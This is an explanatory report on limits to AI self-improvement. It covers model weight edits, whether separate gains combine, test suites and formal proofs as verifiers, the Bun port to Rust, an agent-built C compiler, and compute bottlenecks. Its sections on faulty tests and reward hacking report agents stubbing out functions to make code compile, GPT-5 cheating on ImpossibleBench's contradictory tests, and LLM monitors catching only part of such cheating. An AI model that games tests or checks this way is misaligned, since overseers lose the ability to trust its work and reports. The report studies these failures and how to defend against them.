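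In the main series of eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. The other two gained 4.0 and 0.5 points, and the 0.5-point gain could easily be due to chance. Smaller models from the same family failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, while those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and could no longer solve anything.

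The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, so it was simple but not local. It probably helped largely because more answers finished within the length limit. In some cases the original model had reached the right result and then repeated a sentence until it ran out of space. The edit helped the model make better use of an ability it already had, which is a much smaller step than a model giving itself a new ability.

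Every session also started from the original weights, so the 4.0-point and 6.6-point gains come from separate edits, not successive ones. A model with both edits might gain 10.6 points, or less than with either edit alone. A self-improving system would need such gains to accumulate, and this experiment did not test whether they do.

Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT had described a related result, with a much stronger model doing the editing, in a blog post on 2 November. The Rio Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. This edit, too, mainly stopped endless repetition, and Astra could not improve a small Google model that rarely repeated itself. So a tiny change to the weights can fix some faults, but neither project shows that an AI can add knowledge or reasoning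 ability this way.

Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of their model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise, and its accuracy on 200 problems fell from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model then examined the copy, with no information except that some of the values were wrong, and found the faulty matrix. Its correction to that matrix would by itself have restored accuracy to 55.0%, but the model also trimmed extreme values in 19 healthy matrices, and the full repair restored accuracy to only 33.0%. The repair changed about one in 7,700 weights across the 20 matrices.

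A fault in the weights can therefore be in a single place, while small changes elsewhere still do serious damage. This fault was also unusually easy to find, because the largest value in the damaged matrix was 1,397 times the typical one, and that ratio was no higher than 162 in any other matrix the model checked. A weakness such as poor judgement about which experiment to run is unlikely to stand out so clearly.

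AI companies have been able to improve their systems quickly, despite how entangled they are, because training adjusts all the weights together. It calculates how each weight should move to reduce the error, so it can cope with coupling that would defeat piecemeal editing, although companies usually have to pay for more training each time. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, a technology eventually improves only as fast as its most tightly coupled component. That would severely limit self-improvement in such entangled systems, but the model assumes that inventors change components at random, which training does not do.

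Engineers have also tried to build modularity into the weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that they train while leaving the original model unchanged. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a common type of adapter consists of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together have 0.4% as many weights. If the adapter does harm, engineers can remove it and recover the original model exactly, which would be valuable to an AI experimenting on itself. But two adapters used together alter the same internal signals, and if engineers trained them separately, neither was adjusted for the other's effects.

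Mixture-of-experts models are less modular than they look. Many of their layers contain several blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each piece of text to only a few of them, which saves computation. Engineers probably couldn't replace a chemistry expert and leave the rest alone, because the experts and the router normally learn together and the experts may not specialize by subject. Mistral AI looked for subject specialists in its Mixtral model in 2024 and found no obvious division by topic.

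### Whether separate gains add up

Suppose one change makes training 1.2 times as efficient and another makes it 1.5 times as efficient. If they don't interact, the two together make it 1.8 times as efficient. If they fix the same weakness, the second adds little, and if they interfere, the combination may be worse than either alone.

Many published improvements do not carry over to other systems. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, and found that many brought no improvement. The gains first reported may have been due to chance, or they may have depended on details of the programs in which the changes were first tested, which would be a form of coupling.

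Models have since become much larger, so Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 19 mostly newer changes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, using models with 1.2 billion weights. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only two changes clearly helped, each by less than one percentage point, and five clearly hurt. One of the two helpful changes then made training break down in all three attempts on a model with 3 billion weights.

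Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every change, so some that failed might have worked with settings chosen to suit them. Their inventors would then not be at fault, but engineers couldn't adopt those changes without adjusting something else. More encouragingly, all seven promising changes and combinations that completed training at 3 billion weights still beat the unmodified model.

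Two changes to attention allow a direct check on whether gains add up. Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier words matter for the next one. QK-Norm rescales the numbers that attention compares to do this, and Selective Attention helps the model ignore distracting words. The table shows their gains in average test score, in percentage points.

| Change | 1.2 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
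|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Selective Attention | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Both | 0.2 | 1.2 |

If the gains added up, both changes together would raise scores by about 0.9 points in the smaller model and 2.5 in the larger one. The real gains were less than half of that. But these figures come from single runs, and at the smaller size, scores typically varied by about 0.2 points when Zhao and colleagues repeated a run. The larger model's gains are also measured against a single run of the unmodified version. If that run scored low by chance, both separate gains look too large, and adding them counts the error twice. Another combination, QK-Norm with a different formula inside the network's processing layers, did better, gaining 1.7 points in the larger model, more than QK-Norm alone.

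Scaffold changes overlapped as well. In one of ELITE's runs, the starting agent solved 36 of 60 tasks. Of the first seven changes that ELITE successfully merged, six had each raised the total to between 46 and 50 on its own, while the seventh had left an agent that solved only 2. The merged agent solved 49, one fewer than the agent with the best single change. Most of the changes probably fixed the same basic shortcomings of the starting agent, so combining them added little on these tasks. Later rounds raised the total to 52, although two of the five versions that ELITE adopted were worse than the ones they replaced.

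Merging may help more with unfamiliar tasks. Ren and colleagues also ran a version that tested all seven changes in each round and kept only the best. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, well above ELITE, but did worse on the other two benchmarks. They ran this version only once, so the difference could be partly luck.

Gains from different layers may combine better than gains within one layer. ELITE improved an established scaffold around Claude Opus 5.5, raising its score on SWE-bench Pro from 71.7% to 83.3%. Scaffold improvements therefore still helped a far stronger model than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though the gain was less than half of what ELITE had achieved with DeepSeek from a different starting scaffold. This gives some support to Forethought's decision to raise its estimate of r, the returns to research effort, on the grounds that gains from better scaffolds add to those from better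 training methods.

The outlook for modularity is worse within a model's weights. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists interactions between updates among the central constraints on self-improving systems. Twenty candidate changes to a training procedure make 190 possible pairs, and testing whether a pair works together usually takes a training run.

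## Automated tests and proofs for programs

Testing a change to an ordinary program takes much less time and computing power than testing a change to a training procedure. A computer can run thousands of tests on a new version in minutes, and the tests can show that a change broke something even if nobody understands the change. Even an AI that is usually wrong could therefore improve a program steadily, if it proposed many changes and a verifier, such as a test suite or a proof checker, rejected the bad ones.

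### How reliable a check has to be

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 changes to a program, of which 50 are good and 950 are bad. A test passes all the good changes and 1% of the bad ones, or 9.5 on average. Of the 59.5 changes that pass, about 16% are bad, compared with 95% without the test. A test that takes little effort to run can therefore filter a very unreliable programmer's changes so that most of those accepted are good.

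If the test wrongly passes 10% of bad changes, 95 of them get through, and 66% of the accepted changes are bad. If a bad change does as much harm as a good one does good, the stricter test improves the program by the equivalent of about 40 good changes, while the looser one makes it worse overall. The harm and benefit cancel out when a test wrongly passes about 5% of bad changes.

The result also depends on how often the AI proposes something good.

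| Share of proposals that are good | Bad share of accepted changes if the test passes 1% of bad ones | Bad share if it passes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 29% |
| 5% | 16% | 66% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |

As an AI uses up the easy improvements, the remaining ones are harder to find, so fewer of its proposals are good. If it keeps the same tests, a growing share of the changes it accepts will be bad, and it needs stricter tests just to keep its error rate steady. A more capable AI makes better proposals, which pushes the error rate down.

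The money and computing time a check requires matter as much as its accuracy. If 5% of an AI's proposed changes are good, it needs 20 attempts on average to find one. At ten cents per attempt, including the test, a good change costs $2. If each test requires a week-long training run, finding a good change takes 20 weeks of computing.

### Programs with an exact score

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system that searches for programs, depends on checks that take little compute. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a loop between a generator and an evaluator. The generator is a language model that alters some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator, which the user normally supplies, runs and scores each new program. When engineers applied AlphaEvolve to encryption code on Google's chips, it returned only correct, high-scoring programs to its pool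 of programs, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). It also kept some variety in the pool so that the search would not settle too early on one kind of solution.

This method is well suited to speeding up existing code, because the old program provides the right answers and the speedup can be timed. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule had been in use for over a year and recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power on average. AlphaEvolve also found a faster matrix routine that cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

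Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists larger gains from the following year. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. It reduced by 20% the extra data that one of Google's databases writes to storage, and it proposed a circuit that went into the company's next AI chip. Klarna, a payments company and outside customer, used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google reported these figures itself, in an announcement where it did not mention how many attempts failed.

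These results already show a feedback loop, since a Gemini model helped make the training of Gemini models more efficient. The loop is still weak, because if each improvement added 1%, it would take 70 of them to double training efficiency.

Anthropic reports much larger gains on its test of the same ability, in which its models try to speed up a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. According to its system cards, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 about 16.5 times as fast that November. Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours for a fourfold speed-up. But a sixteenfold speed-up is possible only if the starting program was far from optimal. Google's engineers had worked on their training code for years, so the 1% is a better guide to how much faster important code can still get.

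People also still have to decide what the evaluator should reward. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that expert users of AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often recognized a missing constraint only when they saw the early results. Automatic search can make trial and error almost effortless without speeding up the work of deciding what to reward, so Amdahl's law applies here too.

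### Bun's port to a new language

Programmers can also use an old program to check its replacement. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its programmers had written it in Zig, a language in which they have to release memory by hand. If they forget, the program slowly fills the computer's memory, and if they release memory too early, the program may crash. Rust, another language, releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most programs that would release it too early.

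*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator moved it from Zig to Rust in eleven days in May. Sumner now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code, and he thought three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year to rewrite it. During that year they could not have fixed bugs or added features, so the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig.

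Bun's tests were in TypeScript, one of the languages that Bun runs, so they worked equally well on both versions. On one operating system, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. One copy translated a file, and two others looked for faults in the translation. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the translator's reasons for it.

Once all the code was in place, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them. Two days after the first full test run, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six supported platforms, and Sumner wrote that nobody had skipped or deleted any. The computing would have cost a customer about $165,000.

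Outside evidence supports much of this account. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on Bun. Prisma, a company that uses Bun, reran an earlier memory test. The old version had used over 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the new version peaked at about 120 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. Bun (2026) dates the first stable release in Rust to 20 August.

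The tests missed at least 19 regressions. In one case, a line looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. The Zig version checked an assumption and, as part of the check, added a file to a list. Rust leaves out this type of check in the version that users receive, so the file was added only in the version that programmers use for debugging. In another case, an agent left in place a temporary value that lowered the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit.

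The Rust version also failed one test because of an improvement. The test gave Bun data nested 25,000 levels deep and passed only if Bun refused it with an error message. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the data successfully.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objected to the argument that the tests were good enough to justify shipping the port. He asked why anyone would trust the tests to catch the faults in a million new lines when they had missed so many in the old code. He also argued that programmers get rid of bugs mainly by spending time on them, which the Bun team could have done in Zig.

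Kelley is right that passing the tests does not make a program correct, but the port had the easier goal of behaving like the old version, and the tests are better evidence of that. Rust's compiler then caught a class of faults that the tests had often missed. Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, though some of those fixes came from work after the port. Kelley's other argument may well be true of human teams, but it supports the case for AI because agents save programming time.

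The Bun port is good evidence that AI can make software easier to maintain. Lanier thought legacy code would increasingly dominate large programs, and a program's language is one of the hardest parts of that legacy to replace. The port is weaker evidence about improvement in general. Sumner deliberately kept Bun's old structure, so its coupling largely remained, and the agents could check the old code whenever they were unsure of the right behaviour. An AI trying to build a more intelligent successor has no finished version to copy.

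### Where the C compiler stopped improving

Agents had more trouble a few months earlier, when they wrote a large program from scratch. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, reports that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a processor, for the language C in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines, passed 99% of most standard test suites and could build a working Linux kernel.

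Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent most of his effort on the tests and other parts of the agents' environment. He wrote that the verifier had to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. Compiling the Linux kernel was a difficult test because it either worked or didn't, so all 16 agents found the same fault, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's work. Carlini then compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random few with the agents' new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve those few files, so different agents could look for different faults. Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed together.

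Near the end, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini set up stricter automatic tests to keep such changes out. The tests protected what already worked but did not supply correct changes to replace the ones they rejected. He tried hard to remove several remaining limitations and mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept causing regressions. For example, Opus could not produce a small enough version of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, so its compiler uses GCC for that step.

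This is some of the most direct evidence that software written by an AI is hard to maintain. The agents had good tests, plenty of computing time and no legacy code from human programmers, yet their progress still became very slow. However, the limit seems to depend on the model. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, while Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Three months later, the port of Bun, which used a stronger model, reached about 780,000 lines. Porting a program is easier than writing a new one, so comparing the two projects doesn't show how quickly the limit is rising.

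Other programmers found faults that the tests had missed. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) tried unusual examples and found that the compiler handled many rare features of C correctly, but accepted many programs that it should have rejected, such as one that declared two variables with the same name in the same place. A test suite made up only of valid programs cannot detect that kind of fault. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, read the code and, in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), called the compiler real progress, comparable to the work of a strong team of undergraduates. But he thought some design choices served to pass the tests and that the compiler would not work well far beyond them. He also saw nothing new in its design, and pointed out that new ideas have no existing test suite.

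### What a proof adds

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take 10^22 years. Formal verification covers every input at once by treating the program as a mathematical object and proving a theorem about it.

1. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement in formal logic of what the program must do.
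2. A tool translates the program into the same logic, or the programmer writes it in a language that already has a logical meaning.
3. A person or an AI writes a proof that every possible run of the program meets the specification.
4. A proof checker, which can be a small and simple program, goes through the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules.

The specification for a program that sorts a list might require the output to be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. So the specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

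Unlike a test suite, a sound proof checker rejects every invalid proof, however convincing it looks, rather than letting through 1% or 10% of them. In the earlier example, even an AI that got only one proof in a thousand right could find a valid one without accepting any bad ones, provided it could make enough attempts. This makes proofs almost ideal for an AI that is often wrong but can keep trying.

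Human labour used to make proofs too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel verified by an Australian team. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, reported about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of new tools, while designing and programming the kernel had taken about two. The work uncovered 144 faults, after testing and use had found only 16. At the same rate per line of code, a proof for the Rust version of Bun would take about 1,800 person-years.

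Verification can also make a program harder to maintain unless a person or machine can easily repair the proof, since any change to the code may invalidate parts of it. The seL4 team found that changes affecting many parts of the kernel forced them to redo far more of the proof than local changes did.

AI systems have begun to prove programs correct. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he reported that Claude had rewritten zlib, a widely used data-compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. Claude also proved that decompressing data compressed by the program always returns the original. De Moura has an interest in Lean's success, and zlib is a small library with a very clear purpose. But Claude is a general-purpose model without special training in verification, so the result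 suggests that proofs could come to take much less effort.

A checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what people wanted. For example, a program that copied its input unchanged would satisfy the theorem about zlib, since the original would always come back, but it would compress nothing. The theorem must therefore be supplemented with further theorems or ordinary tests.

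A proof about a program also depends on the assumption that everything beneath the program works correctly. The original seL4 proof assumed this of the C compiler, the hardware and some low-level code. In April 2026, the programmer Kiran Gopinathan fed millions of random inputs to the Lean version of zlib. Gopinathan found no faults in the verified code, but did find memory faults in Lean's own supporting software and in an unverified part of the program, which a malicious file could crash.

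For an AI trying to improve itself, proofs are most useful where the right behaviour is already known. It could prove that a faster training routine gives the same results as the old one, then use it without further testing. It could do the same for parts of its scaffold. But it couldn't prove that a new architecture will learn better, because nobody can write down in formal logic what learning better means.

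### Faulty tests and reward hacking

Even widely used benchmarks of programming ability contain many errors. People had checked all 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about one in six of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, which inflates their scores. Another OpenAI audit found faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro, one of the benchmarks on which Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

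A test that rejects good changes wastes effort and also raises the share of bad changes among those that pass. If the strict test in the earlier example also rejected half of the good changes, 25 good and 9.5 bad ones would get through, and the bad share would rise from 16% to 28%.

Faults in a check do more damage when the AI can look for them. Reward hacking means passing a check without achieving what it was meant to verify, like a pupil who passes an exam by finding the answer sheet. The arithmetic above assumed that the test passes a fixed share of bad changes. That share rises if the AI searches for anything that passes, or has been trained on such tests, because more of its bad changes will be ones the test misses.

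Cheating can greatly affect measurements of a model's ability. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

A milder case occurred during Bun's port. Sumner told the agents to get every part to compile, and some of them replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones, which the compiler accepted. He noticed this because he was reading the output himself. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped after a few hours.

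In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues measured two defences against AI agents that cheat on tests. They altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. No honest solution could pass, so any pass was cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in one version of the experiment. The first defence, hiding the tests from the agents, reduced cheating almost to zero. The second, having a separate language model read each attempt, caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on short exercises but only 42 to 65% on tasks in larger programs.

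Hiding the tests was clearly the stronger defence, but agents use failing tests to find out what is wrong with their work, and those that wrote the C compiler would have made little progress without them. Developers can keep some tests visible and others hidden, as the AIDE² team did with part of its data. But each time developers use the hidden tests to choose between versions, they learn a little about those tests, and after enough rounds they may be selecting versions that pass the hidden tests by luck or through loopholes.

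Separate graders have a different weakness, which is that their errors can overlap. If two independent graders each miss 10% of bad changes, only 1% get past both. If the graders are copies of the same model, they probably miss many of the same faults, and the figure could be much closer to 10%. Performance on large programs is also the hardest to grade and the most relevant to self-improvement.

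### Bach's objection

The software tester James Bach raised a broader objection long before AI systems could program. In *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It* (2007), he wrote that he could not take the singularity seriously until he saw "a workable test plan" for it. He argued that a program clever enough to take over from humanity would need an even cleverer program to debug it, which would need another, and so on. He predicted that the resources needed to overcome this "Complexity Barrier" would approach infinity.

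The regress doesn't hold, because checking something is often much easier than making it. A proof checker can be far simpler than the programs whose proofs it checks, and Bun's tests did not have to be more sophisticated than Bun. Bach also offered no evidence for infinite cost. When a reader pressed him, he took a more moderate position, saying he hoped that reliability problems would slow rapid change and give people time to adjust while they patiently overcame those problems.

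Bach's questions about what to test have held up better. He asked which features an artificial intelligence is supposed to have and how anyone would know they were reliable. He pointed out that a program that wins at chess may be no help with your taxes. Today's models can do both, but success on a test still may not carry over to the ability it is meant to measure. The C compiler passed 99% of most test suites and still accepted invalid programs. Nobody can write a complete test for general intelligence, so Bach's objection is strongest against the idea that an AI could check its successor the way Bun's tests checked the Rust version.

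### Human review

Where tests are incomplete, people have traditionally read each change before it entered the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that the company accepts into its code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

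The company reached its target after ten months. By comparing each developer's output before and after they began using AI, He and colleagues estimated that AI had raised output per person about 1.5-fold. The estimate carries some uncertainty because the developers chose when to start. The extra changes were larger than before and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so the engineers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

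AI raised output by about 44% in repositories the company had created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could easily be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern languages and tools, so age may not be the whole explanation. Still, this difference is what one would expect if old code is hard for AI programmers to change, as it is for human ones.

Meanwhile, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference with automatic reviewers.

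| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But programmers undo a change only when they notice a problem, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Lenient reviewers could let such problems build up for years before they show.

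Other companies' data are less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the median gap between these and pull requests with such traces was 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more equally, so a few very active people may have caused it. The review rate fell below 30% among the contributors who automated the most, whom the paper calls fleet operators. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so they already relied on review less than others did.

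If people had to read every change, their reading speed would limit how fast an AI could improve software, however good its proposals were. The company in the study avoided part of that limit by having people read less. Based on the arithmetic of accepted and rejected changes, this is safe only if the automatic reviewers catch about as many bad changes as the people did, which nobody has yet measured.

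## Experiments as the test of a better AI

A test suite can show that a training program runs without faults, but not that it produces a more capable model. Suppose an engineer doubles the size of the adjustments that training makes to the weights. The program still passes the same tests. The larger adjustments might help the model learn faster, or they might keep undoing what it has already learned, and nobody can tell which by reading the code. To find out, the engineer has to train a model and measure what it can do.

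### From a small run to a finished model

A full training run is too expensive to do for every idea, so researchers first train a small model with and without the change. Chance is the main source of error at this stage, because training usually starts from random weights and two runs of the same program produce slightly different models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a test in which AI agents had to get a small model's loss below 3.28. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The company accepted a result only if the average loss over eight runs was below 3.27859, which left about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. This implies that the loss of a single run typically varied by about 0.0013.

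Smaller improvements are harder to distinguish from chance. Researchers need four times as many runs to halve the noise in an average, so if a 2% improvement shows up reliably in two runs, a 1% improvement needs eight and a 0.5% improvement needs 32. Once the large improvements run out, recognizing the remaining ones takes far more computing, even for an AI that never runs out of ideas.

Researchers then have to extrapolate, and may do so by training models of several sizes, drawing a curve through the results and extending it to the size they want. This goes wrong when a change has different effects at different sizes. Suppose one change saves 20% of the computing at 100 million weights, but the saving shrinks by 5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Another uses 5% more computing at 100 million weights, but improves by 5 percentage points with each tenfold increase. At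 100 billion weights, the first saves 5% and the second saves 10%. A laboratory that tested only the smallest size would choose the wrong one. Such mistakes could mean missing large gains, because the largest efficiency gains have come from inventions whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer, according to research cited by METR (2026).

A company can usually afford the full training run only once, and that run tests many changes together. If the model performs worse than expected, engineers can't easily tell which change was responsible. Some faults also appear only in larger models. For example, one change to the Transformer helped at 1.2 billion weights but made training break down at 3 billion.

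Finally, someone has to evaluate the finished model. A lower loss doesn't guarantee better programming or reasoning, and the benchmarks that measure those abilities suffer from faulty tests and reward hacking. For recursive self-improvement, the ability that matters most is AI research, which is slow to test because a research project can take months.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Improvement is much faster when experiments take minutes and are judged by a single number. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a language model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight chips. A loss of 3.28 is equivalent to guessing the next piece of text from about 27 equally likely options.

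Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors to the speedrun set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, making training 31 times as fast. Speed doubled about every four and a half months. A METR researcher used Claude Code to help sort the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, ideas adapted from earlier work made it a further 3.0 times as fast, and ideas invented for the speedrun made it only a further 1.6 times as fast. Most of the progress therefore came from catching up with published research, which a laboratory at the frontier can't do. The 1.6 may understate what the contributors could have invented, since they had little reason to invent anything while they could still borrow.

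Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of the ideas in these four as deep, but neither were those in most recent human records, so four cases are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower. One agent noticed that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months. Nobody has published how many failed attempts preceded these four successes or how much the people guided the agents.

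Earlier agents had done badly even when told what to change. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 19 of the human records, each time starting from the program that held the previous record. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. With three descriptions of the change, including pseudocode, the best recovered about 46%. When the best agent had to build on its own programs instead of the human ones, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third.

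The models in that experiment date from early 2025, and newer ones are far better. Prime Intellect later ran 153 attempts with 18 models on a version of the speedrun that measures training steps instead of minutes. The agents had no internet access and started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry reportedly needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% of it and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

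Fable's improvements also quickly became harder to find. It saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 in the next 7.7 days. This was a favourable case, because the company usually started several attempts with each model and continued the most promising one. No agent found a fundamentally new method. In an earlier experiment with about 10,000 training runs, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

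### Autoresearch and larger models

In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a much simpler loop. An agent reads a training program, changes something and trains a small model, typically for five minutes. It keeps the change if the loss falls and otherwise restores the old program. VentureBeat reports that one agent ran 126 experiments overnight and reduced the loss by about 3%.

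In a two-day run, an agent tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped and also worked on larger models. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a saving of 11%, or about 0.6% per successful change. Tobias Lütke, head of the online shopping company Shopify, tried autoresearch on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments, according to Fortune (2026). His model had probably had less tuning beforehand, which would have left easier improvements to find.

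Karpathy's result is encouraging evidence that small experiments can guide larger ones, but Fortune describes the larger model as still fairly small. The best evidence at full scale is Muon, which a contributor to the speedrun invented to calculate how to adjust the weights. The companies behind Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two leading open models, later used it in training. But Muon was one of 77 records, and people remember the successes. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that the methods its agents found would work in real model training, and METR expects that tricks suited only to small models won't work on larger ones.

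### Whether researchers can replace computing power

If small experiments are a poor guide, a laboratory needs large ones, and a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how serious this problem is by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which is how easily one can replace the other.

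In a taxi firm, cars and drivers can't replace each other, so their elasticity of substitution is 0. If every car is already on the road, hiring more drivers adds no journeys. Gas and electric heaters can easily replace each other, so their elasticity is high. Economists call two inputs complements if their elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

The standard formula shows why this matters. If C is computing power and L is labour, both measured relative to their starting amounts, and the two are equally important at the start, then

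research effort = (½ · C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C times L. With computing power fixed, it gives these results:

| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

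If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. Progress can then keep speeding up on fixed hardware only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because it would also let a fixed number of human researchers cause an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, the familiar condition applies and r must be greater than 1. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must be greater than 1, which is much harder to meet. With a share of one-third, r has to be above 3.

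Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace researchers with chips, it should buy much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper. The companies did, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes.

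But leading models also grew much larger during this period, so a useful experiment may have needed more computing power. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that experiments and researchers can't substitute for each other, as with taxis and drivers.

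The same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose wages stay the same while computing becomes ten times cheaper, and a company uses a hundred times as much of it per researcher. This looks like an elasticity of 2, a strong response to the lower price. But if the company's leading models now need a hundred times as much computing, each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before. Each experiment costs ten times as much, yet the company has not replaced any with labour, so the elasticity is 0.

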